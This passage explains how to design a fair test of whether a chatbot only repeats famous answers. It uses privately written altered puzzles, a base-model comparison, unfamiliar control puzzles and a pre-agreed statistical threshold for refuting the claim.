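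The next step is to choose a task on which a parrot and a problem-solver would behave differently. A researcher could take 200 well-known puzzles and change one fact in each so that the famous answer is wrong. In the altered bat-and-ball puzzle, the two cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar, not a dollar more than the ball. The ball now costs ten cents, but a system that repeats what people write about this puzzle will output five. The altered versions should be newly written and kept private until the test, so that the chatbot can't have been trained on them.

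The chatbot's score means little without a comparison, most naturally to its own base model, which everyone accepts is a next-token predictor. The base model needs a few solved examples in the prompt so that it answers the questions, and the comparison is possible only if the developer has released the base model. The test also needs unfamiliar puzzles with the same structure, such as a kettle and lid that cost $7.30 together when the kettle costs $7. If the chatbot answers 15 cents for the lid as often as it answers five cents for the ball, it is misreading the question rather than repeating a famous answer. Giving the puzzles to people would be useful too, since many of them will also rush to the answer they remember.

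Finally, you agree on a result that would refute the claim. Say the base model gives the famous answer to 120 of the 200 altered puzzles. The sceptic predicts that the chatbot, being the same sort of thing, will do so at least half as often, or 60 times. Luck could easily move a count of 60 by 13 in either direction:

2 × √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 13

So you might agree that the claim would be refuted if the chatbot gave the famous answer fewer than 47 times. More than 73 times would support the claim, if the chatbot rarely makes the same mistake on the unfamiliar puzzles. For any number in between, you would write more puzzles. If the chatbot then gives the famous answer 20 times, the sceptic can still doubt that it understands bats and balls, but can no longer say that it only repeats what people usually write about them.
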